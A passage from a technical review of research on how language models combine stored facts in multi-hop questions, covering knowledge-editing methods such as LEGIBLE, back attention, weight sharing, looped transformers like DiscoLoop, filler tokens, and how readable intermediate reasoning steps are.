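MCircKE's lead over CaKE shrinks from about 15 percentage points in the smallest model to three in the largest.

In an ablation with 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, training only the circuit gave 67.7% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% for training the whole model and 26% for training only the MLPs. Training the same number of random connections gave 15.1%, but that result is weak evidence about reasoning because the model then recalled only 26.4% of the new facts themselves. The comparison with training the whole model is more informative, and it suggests that restricting training to the circuit helps.

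However, to find the circuit, the method needs a multi-hop prompt that relies on the fact. Zhao and colleagues build this prompt from the single-hop statements that MQuAKE supplies for each case, so the prompt appears to describe the same chain they later test. But someone who edits a person's citizenship usually can't foresee whether users will ask about the country's capital, language or head of state. Zhao and colleagues found that circuits for different questions overlap far more than random selections of the same size, so one circuit might work for several questions, but they leave reusing circuits to future work.

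The results also don't separate questions that end in the new object from questions that use it as a bridge, so part of the gain could come from training the model to produce the new object in the modules that handle multi-hop prompts. The hidden states give some evidence that the edit also changes the bridge. After edits to the first hop, the new bridge entity's median rank under the logit lens in the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and many edits to overlapping circuits could interfere with each other.

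### Training the bridge representation directly

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, follows from the finding that fine-tuning teaches a model to output a new entity while its state for the bridge phrase still resembles the old one. It adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the new fact and its paraphrases. L_read compares the hidden state h(d) at the end of a description, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", with a target state e:

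L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

If the new fact makes her a citizen of Latvia, e is the original model's state at the end of "This is about Latvia". L_keep has the same form, but applies to three other people and penalizes any change from the original model's states for their countries. Shi weights the two terms by w = 3 and applies them at a single layer, such as layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The model writes the descriptions itself, and training uses no multi-hop questions.

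The table covers 213 two-hop questions in which the new fact supplies only the bridge entity. The "neighbours kept" rows show how many correct answers about other subjects with the same relation stay correct after the edit.

| | Fine-tuning | CaKE | AlphaEdit | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-hop accuracy | 30% | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, neighbours kept | 42% | 39% | 98% | 66% |
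| Llama 3 8B, two-hop accuracy | 30% | 34% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, neighbours kept | 26% | 25% | 99% | 46% |
| Qwen3 8B, two-hop accuracy | 30% | 31% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, neighbours kept | 33% | 31% | 93% | 62% |

The unedited models answered 54%, 51% and 52% of the same chains with their original facts. LEGIBLE therefore makes a new fact easier to combine than the facts the models learned in ordinary training. In the Lipnitskaya example, a question about her country's official language got "Latvia" after fine-tuning, "Russian" after CaKE and "Latvian" after LEGIBLE.

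Memorized answers can't explain much of this. For 31 of the 213 questions, the answer appears somewhere in the training text. Without those questions, LEGIBLE still scores 66% on Qwen2.5, compared with 21% for fine-tuning. It also scores 69% on questions that contain none of the descriptions used in training.

Shi also varied only the target state. Training the bridge towards the vector that makes the model output the entity's name gave 22 to 23% across the three models, and training it towards an unrelated entity gave 15 to 23%. So pushing the bridge state towards just any vector associated with the name isn't enough, and that includes the kind of output vector that memory injection uses.

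The comparison with the models' own facts is less reliable. The scoring counts a right answer only if it appears in the first ten tokens. Shi notes that unedited models often write out their reasoning while trained ones answer briefly, so some of the unedited models' right answers may have come too late to count. Under a stricter rule that also rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer, Qwen2.5 scores 50% with LEGIBLE and 35% with its own facts.

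The damage to neighbouring facts is smaller than with fine-tuning but still large. Llama 3 loses more than half of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, even though the loss function includes a term meant to protect them. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share kept from 64% to 80% without lowering two-hop accuracy. AlphaEdit keeps almost all neighbouring facts and roughly matches the unedited models on these questions, so it may be the better choice for changing a first-hop fact when side effects are unacceptable.

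In the MQuAKE tests, each new fact had its own set of LoRA weights. Shi also taught sets of 20 facts at once to Llama 3, using Balesni and colleagues' combinations of invented and natural facts. The model answered 49% of those two-hop questions correctly with LEGIBLE, compared with 17% with fine-tuning and 67% when the prompt named the bridge entity. An editor might need to update many more than 20 facts.

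### Rewriting facts the model already knows

LEGIBLE can also repair failed compositions without adding new information. Shi retrained Qwen2.5 on true first-hop facts it already had, then asked two-hop questions whose second relation had not appeared in training. In the running example, this would mean retraining the model on the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and then asking where the performer was born.

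On 203 questions for which the original model could answer both single hops, LEGIBLE raised accuracy from 75% to 89%, while fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. LEGIBLE corrected 37 of the 50 questions that the original model had failed, but got ten wrong that it had answered correctly. The questions described the bridge entity in a phrase that Shi had not used in training, so neither a memorized answer nor a memorized description can explain the gain. Side effects were small here, with accuracy on neighbouring facts falling from 89% to 86%.

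This is stronger evidence of repaired composition than CREME's result, because it tests second facts that played no part in the edit. The repairer still has to know the first fact, but can store it before anyone asks a question, without foreseeing the second hop. The approach may be hard to scale. When Shi rewrote all 213 facts in one set of weights, accuracy rose only to 81%, less than half the improvement from rewriting them one at a time.

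## Architectures that let a model reuse its layers

The repairs described so far leave the network's structure alone, so someone has to choose the layers to patch, supply the bridge entity or retrain a fact. A different architecture could remove the constraint itself. In an ordinary transformer, the weights in layers 3 to 10 can't add facts about John Lennon if the model first represents him in layer 15. Researchers have tried four changes:

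| Change | How it works | Can a bridge found late reach a fact stored early? |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding states back | In a second run, a lower layer can read states from higher layers of the first run | Yes |
| Sharing weights | Upper layers use the same weights as lower layers | Yes, because the upper layers hold the same facts |
| Looping the stack | The final hidden states go through all the layers again | Yes |
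| Adding positions | The prompt contains extra tokens before the answer | No |

Sharing weights across layers can be equivalent to looping. An eight-layer model whose upper four layers use the weights of the lower four does the same computation as a four-layer model run twice. Looping is more flexible because the number of passes can vary.

### Back attention

Yu and colleagues developed back attention after studying prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The state at "mother" strongly supports "Maria" only in the upper layers, where few layers remain to find her husband. Back attention makes that state available lower down:

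1. Run the prompt normally and save the hidden states from every layer.
2. At a chosen lower layer, let each position attend to the saved states from the higher layers, and add the result to the layer's input.
3. Run the model again from that layer upwards and read the answer.

In ordinary attention, the queries (what a position looks for), the keys (what the queries are compared with) and the values (what attention passes on) all come from the same layer's states h:

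A = softmax(h W_q (h W_k)ᵀ / √d′) h W_v W_o

Back attention has its own four matrices. It takes the queries from the lower layer and the keys and values from the higher ones:

B = softmax(h_low W′_q (h_high W′_k)ᵀ / √d′) h_high W′_v W′_o

Back-patching also copies hidden states from later layers to earlier ones, but it replaces the whole state at one position, and the experimenter chooses the layers. With back attention, the model learns which states to use and can move information between positions.

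Yu and colleagues first tested back attention on addition, using small models trained from scratch. Their data contained 12,150 sums of two numbers and 6,188 sums of three, using numbers from 0 to 99. Adding three numbers resembles a two-hop question because the model must add two of them before adding the third. A one-layer transformer got 83.8% right, a two-layer transformer 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8%.

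The one-layer model with back attention has 56.7% of the two-layer model's parameters, but its layer runs twice, so it saves memory but not computation. A one-layer model that runs its layer twice without back attention would have been a useful comparison, because the second pass alone might explain the gain. Some of the accuracy also probably comes from memorized sums, since this range has only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers and the 12,150 two-number sums must therefore include repeats.

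To add back attention to a pretrained model, Yu and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only the new matrices. In Llama 7B, accuracy on sums of three numbers rose from 67.1% to 93.2% when layer 6 received the feedback. Results fluctuated in lower layers and declined steadily in higher ones. They then used layer 6 in five other models:

| Accuracy before → after | Two-hop facts | One-digit arithmetic | SVAMP | MultiArith | StrategyQA |
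|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 → 47.8% | 72.7 → 97.0% | 55.7 → 69.3% | 21.1 → 88.9% | 65.1 → 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 → 42.7% | 74.6 → 98.5% | 56.0 → 70.7% | 30.0 → 86.2% | 65.4 → 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 → 37.0% | 49.3 → 92.9% | 44.3 → 62.0% | 15.0 → 52.8% | 62.0 → 86.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 → 40.1% | 51.9 → 87.4% | 63.0 → 71.7% | 26.1 → 47.2% | 71.5 → 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9 → 34.6% | 64.0 → 98.2% | 81.7 → 83.0% | 82.8 → 87.9% | 71.2 → 91.4% |

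The two-hop questions come from Biran and colleagues' dataset. SVAMP and MultiArith contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts.

Every model gained at least 30 percentage points on two-hop facts, but the comparison is between models trained on the task and models that were not. Any fine-tuning can teach a model the expected answer format and which answers are common. A better control would train the same number of new weights on the same examples without giving them access to higher layers.

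The learned attention pattern is more specific evidence, although this is only one example. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", back attention at the last position drew mainly on the state at "mother" in layers 27 to 30, where you would expect to find support for "Maria".

Yu and colleagues estimate that generating each token with back attention takes about 1.8 times as much computation as usual. That fits a 32-layer model, where rerunning the 26 layers from layer 6 upwards adds 26/32, or 81%. If a chain of thought takes 50 tokens and a direct answer takes two, answering directly with back attention takes only as much computation as 3.6 ordinary tokens, instead of 50. The new matrices would add about 0.03% to Llama 3 8B's parameters at an inner width of 160, which Yu and colleagues used in the one-layer test.

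### Sharing weights between lower and upper layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* found that a small transformer failed on some two-hop questions because its upper layers had never learned the second fact. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers avoids this problem. For example, if layers 5 to 8 reuse the weights of layers 1 to 4, the weights that store the fact that John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono run again in the upper layers, by which time the model may have identified Lennon as the answer to the first hop.

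The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions, depending on which of the two facts had been part of other two-hop questions in training.

| Facts used in other compositions | Ordinary GPT-style model | GPT-style, shared weights | Llama-style, shared weights | GPT-style, shared weights, Wikidata text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second only | Over 80% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
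| First only | Near 0% | 97% | 83% | 79% |
| Neither | Near 0% | 84% | 54% | 66% |

With shared weights, the model can use a second fact that it has seen only in isolation. An appendix gives lower figures for the GPT-style model, 80% in the second row and 60% in the fourth. The number of layers may explain some of the difference, because among looped models with 4 to 24 layers, the deeper ones did better on the hardest questions.

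Having the fact in the upper layers helps only if those layers can use the state they receive. The lower layers look up Lennon's spouse from the vector for his name, but in the second pass they receive a hidden state that the model produced while processing "Imagine" and "performer". Shared weights make these two inputs more alike. They raised the cosine similarity from about zero to 0.81 between the bridge state after layer 5 and the state after layer 1 for the entity's name.

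Two further experiments tested whether the model could get the same benefit without sharing weights. In the first, the researchers regularly trained the upper four layers on all the single facts, feeding the token vectors directly into layer 5. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the first fact had been used in compositions, but it reached only about 4% when neither had, and fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the second had. In the second experiment, they trained the two halves separately on the single facts, which raised accuracy to 15% when neither fact had been used in compositions and 25% when only the second had. Putting the facts in both halves therefore solves part of the problem, but the shared weights also seem to keep the representations compatible.

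Sharing weights saves little computation per training step, because the model still runs eight layers. The shared-weight model trained for 1.2 million steps (87 hours) and the ordinary one for 3.5 million (263 hours). The ordinary model had almost three times as much training and still failed on the questions that the shared-weight model could answer.

### Feeding back a token's vector

Looping doesn't always work this well. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer that ran its layers twice before answering. They used two separate sets of 5,000 invented facts, each with 500 entities and the same 50 relations. The model was trained on every individual fact in both sets, but on two-hop questions about only the first set, 10,000 in total.

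The model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set, but only 8.3% of those about the second. This test is harder than the one in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, which withheld only 5% of a single set of facts from compositions, so the entities in those facts could still appear in many other compositions. The model in that paper also trained on many more two-hop questions.

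Fu and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for the bridge entity after the first pass. The correct entity had a probability of almost exactly 1 for both sets of facts. The same layers could also recall each individual fact in one pass. So the model had the bridge entity in time and had access to the second fact, but it still usually failed on the second set of facts.

What remained was the form of the bridge's representation. The cosine similarity between the hidden state and the bridge entity's token vector was only 0.33 for the first set and 0.27 for the second. To test whether this mattered, Fu and colleagues changed the state between the two passes, without any further training:

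h′ = (1 − α) h + α · norm(W[b])

Here b is the entity that the logit lens ranks first, and W[b] is its token vector. In the running example, the model would find John Lennon in the first pass, and the second pass would receive a state closer to the one it receives when given his name. Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both sets approached 100% with α around 0.5.

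This is unusually clear evidence that a bridge entity can be decodable early enough but represented in the wrong form. The intervention uses the model's own reading, so nobody has to supply the right entity. However, cosine similarity is a crude measure of the problem, since it differs by only 0.06 between the two sets while accuracy differs by 63 percentage points. Training on compositions may have taught the model to use the imperfect states for entities in the first set but not the second.

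Fu and colleagues built the correction into an architecture, also called DiscoLoop. Between passes, it converts each hidden state into a probability p for every token v and averages the token vectors by these probabilities:

Φ(h) = Σ p_v(h) W[v], where p(h) = softmax(W h / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the average favours the most likely token. The next pass then receives the original state plus this average:

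h_next = h + α · RMSNorm(Φ(h))

RMSNorm rescales the vector, and α is either fixed or learned separately for each token. If the first pass assigns nearly all the probability to Lennon, the second pass receives something close to the vector for his name. If the first pass splits the probability between Lennon and McCartney, the second receives a mixture of both vectors, along with the original state.

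One model in the comparison had separate weights for the second pass, so it used the same amount of computation but had twice as many layer parameters. The English version of the task used sentences like "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie" and questions in two word orders.

| | Symbols, first set | Symbols, second set | English, first set | English, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | Below 20% | About 0% | 20–40% | About 0% |
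| Plain loop | About 70% | Below 10% | About 90% | Mostly fails |
| DiscoLoop | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% | About 95% |

On three-hop questions, DiscoLoop was also nearly perfect on the first set and had substantial success on the second, where both other models failed completely.

The training curves show that both looped models at first memorized the two-hop training questions and could answer them after a single pass, while accuracy on new questions stayed near zero. Later, the models stopped relying on this shortcut, and single-pass accuracy collapsed just as accuracy on new questions jumped. The change happened earlier and more abruptly in DiscoLoop, at around epoch 500.

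The symbolic task gives every entity its own token, but ordinary tokenizers split many names. The averaged vector for John Lennon might therefore mostly represent "John", which he shares with many other people. The original hidden state would still be available, but the correction could be less useful for such names.

### Longer chains in looped models

If a looped model finds one entity after another, researchers should be able to follow the chain through its passes and redirect it. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* tests this on two models that Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues released with *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026). The models learned invented facts and answer questions that give a starting entity and a list of relations, but none of the entities in between. Each model runs repeatedly through a block of four layers. In training, one always made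 six passes through the block, while the other made a varying number. Kohli and colleagues had found that longer chains need more passes, and that the number needed rises in steps.

Linear probes recovered the intermediate entities in the order of the chain on both six-hop and twelve-hop questions. The model with six passes reached 80% accuracy after four passes on six-hop questions and after all six on twelve-hop questions. Six passes amount to 24 layers, or about two layers per hop on the twelve-hop questions, so a pass can cover more than one hop.

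To find out whether the model uses the entities that the probes detect, the researchers intervened on ten-hop questions in the six-pass model. At the start of a pass, they identified the last entity up to which they could decode the whole chain. They then took a second question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations, and replaced part of the first question's state:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

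P keeps only the directions the probe uses to tell entities apart, so the rest of the state stays the same. If the model uses the decoded entity, it should continue from the new entity and give the second question's answer.

It did so in 79 to 99% of cases, depending on when the researchers intervened. After one more pass, the next two entities also matched the new chain in 81 to 98% of cases. The third matched in 31 to 71%, and the fourth hardly changed. The new final answer almost never appeared before the fifth pass, even when the researchers intervened in the first, so the patch probably did not insert the answer directly.

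From the second pass on, patches along random directions produced the predicted answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often than patches along the probe's directions. In the first pass, however, random patches produced it in 51% of cases, so the first-pass result is weaker evidence about the probe's directions. As another control, the researchers inserted a state for the same entity taken from a question that reached it by a different route. From the second pass on, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases, which suggests that it represents an entity in much the same way whichever route led there.

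This is some of the strongest evidence for sequential look-ups because it connects the order in which entities appear with their effect on later entities and the answer. But the model has a vocabulary of only 217 tokens, including the relations, and was trained specifically on such chains.

Recalling even a single fact can take several passes. In a separate experiment, the same researchers taught looped models the birthplaces, employers and other details of invented people, then measured how much information about a fact a decoder could recover after each pass. When a four-pass model had learned about 20,000 people, the decoder could recover 95% of the final amount after two passes on average. With 100,000 people, this took almost 3.8 passes. If a model needs nearly all its passes to recall John Lennon, it may have too few left to find Yoko Ono, so looping could help less as the stored knowledge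 grows.

However, the delay depends on training. When the researchers scored the model's output after every pass and gave each pass its own small readout, the facts became almost fully decodable after the first pass in all eight configurations they tested.

### Extra positions without extra layers

Filler tokens, such as dots, add positions but no layers. If a representation of John Lennon first appears in layer 15, layers 3 to 10 can't use it, even with a thousand dots.

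In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what models do with these positions. They placed dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between the question and the answer in prompts for two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

| Accuracy without → with filler | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two recalled numbers | 21 → 24% | 27 → 36% |
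| Last letter of an unnamed city or element | 61 → 70% | 69 → 75% |
| Solving a chain of equations | 31 → 61% | 18 → 36% |

The letter task is closest to a factual two-hop question. For instance, the model has to give the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, when the prompt doesn't name the city. Filler before the question didn't help on any of these tasks, as expected if the model uses the extra positions to process the question.

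In the first task, the model might have to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The logit lens showed the first number in the early filler positions, the second in later ones, and the sum in the top layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still decodable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts and failed to combine them. The model can do these two look-ups in parallel because neither depends on the other, whereas it has to identify the performer of "Imagine" before it can look up his wife.

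The equations form a chain in which each result depends on the one before. Without filler, the intermediate results appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. In a written chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give the model more positions for its usual computation without making that computation deeper.

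Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the filler positions by transplanting the keys and values stored there from one run into another. They paired questions that add the same number to different recalled facts, such as the ages at which two people died. The average rank of the other question's answer improved from 96th to 11th, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, the rank improved from 236th to 15th, but the model gave the other answer in only 6% of cases. The filler positions affect the answer but usually don't determine it alone. The model can still read the original question directly.

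### Evidence from pretraining

Most of the looped models above learned only small sets of invented facts. Fu and colleagues also pretrained three 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of educational web text and mathematics. Each ran its 24 layers four times. Across seven standard benchmarks, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5%, compared with 49.3% for a plain loop and 49.8% for PonderLM, which feeds back only token vectors.

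This is weak evidence about multi-hop reasoning. The differences are small, there was only one model of each kind, and the benchmarks test reading, science questions and common sense rather than chains of recalled facts. The comparison also has no ordinary transformer, so it doesn't show whether looping is a good use of computation. Four passes through 24 layers take about as much computation per token as one pass through 96, and DiscoLoop needs further computation to convert states to token probabilities and back between passes.

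A looped model also has less room for facts than an ordinary model of the same total depth. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* confirms earlier findings that running the weights repeatedly doesn't increase their storage capacity. A developer with a fixed amount of computation therefore has to choose between more stored facts and better access to them. On a two-hop question, a model built to hold more facts may store both of the needed ones but fail to combine them, while a model built for better access may lack one.

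GPT-6 Astra, reportedly a looped model, answers much longer chains than its predecessor, but comparing the two can't isolate the effect of looping because other things changed as well. Fu and colleagues suggest adding loops to large existing models through further pretraining, which would allow a more direct test of that effect.

### Whether the intermediate steps become easier to read

Each pass of a looped model ends with a hidden state that the same layers can take as input, and this state is a natural place to look for intermediate entities. In Fu and colleagues' models, the bridge entity could be read from it almost perfectly with the logit lens. DiscoLoop feeds a token-level reading of the state into the next pass, along with the state itself. A supervisor could record the most likely tokens between passes as a rough list of steps, but the hidden state could carry information that the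 list leaves out.

Looped models also made single facts readable earlier. They reached half of their final readable information after 23 to 65% of their total depth, compared with 81 to 99% for ordinary models with the same number of layer applications.

But a simple lens can miss information in a looped model too. After the first pass, the models' own output layer often predicted stored facts worse than uniform guessing, while a lens trained for that pass could recover some of them. When one pass covers several hops, reading only the states between passes can miss a step. In the released model trained with a varying number of passes, earlier entities became harder to decode as later ones appeared.

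Filler tokens look meaningless in the text, but their hidden states can be informative. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every filler position, subtracted the average across examples and gave the top 50 tokens to other language models to interpret. The best interpreter recovered 82 to 94% of the intermediate values. Without an interpreter, the right value was among the top two tokens in 35 to 85% of cases. The tasks tested have short, clearly defined intermediate values, so less orderly reasoning may be harder to recover.

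Developers could make looped models easier to read by scoring the output after every pass during training, which worked for single facts. For two-hop questions, the same training might be counterproductive, because requiring the model to give "Yoko Ono" after the first pass, before it can use John Lennon in the second, favors memorizing a direct link from "Imagine" to her.
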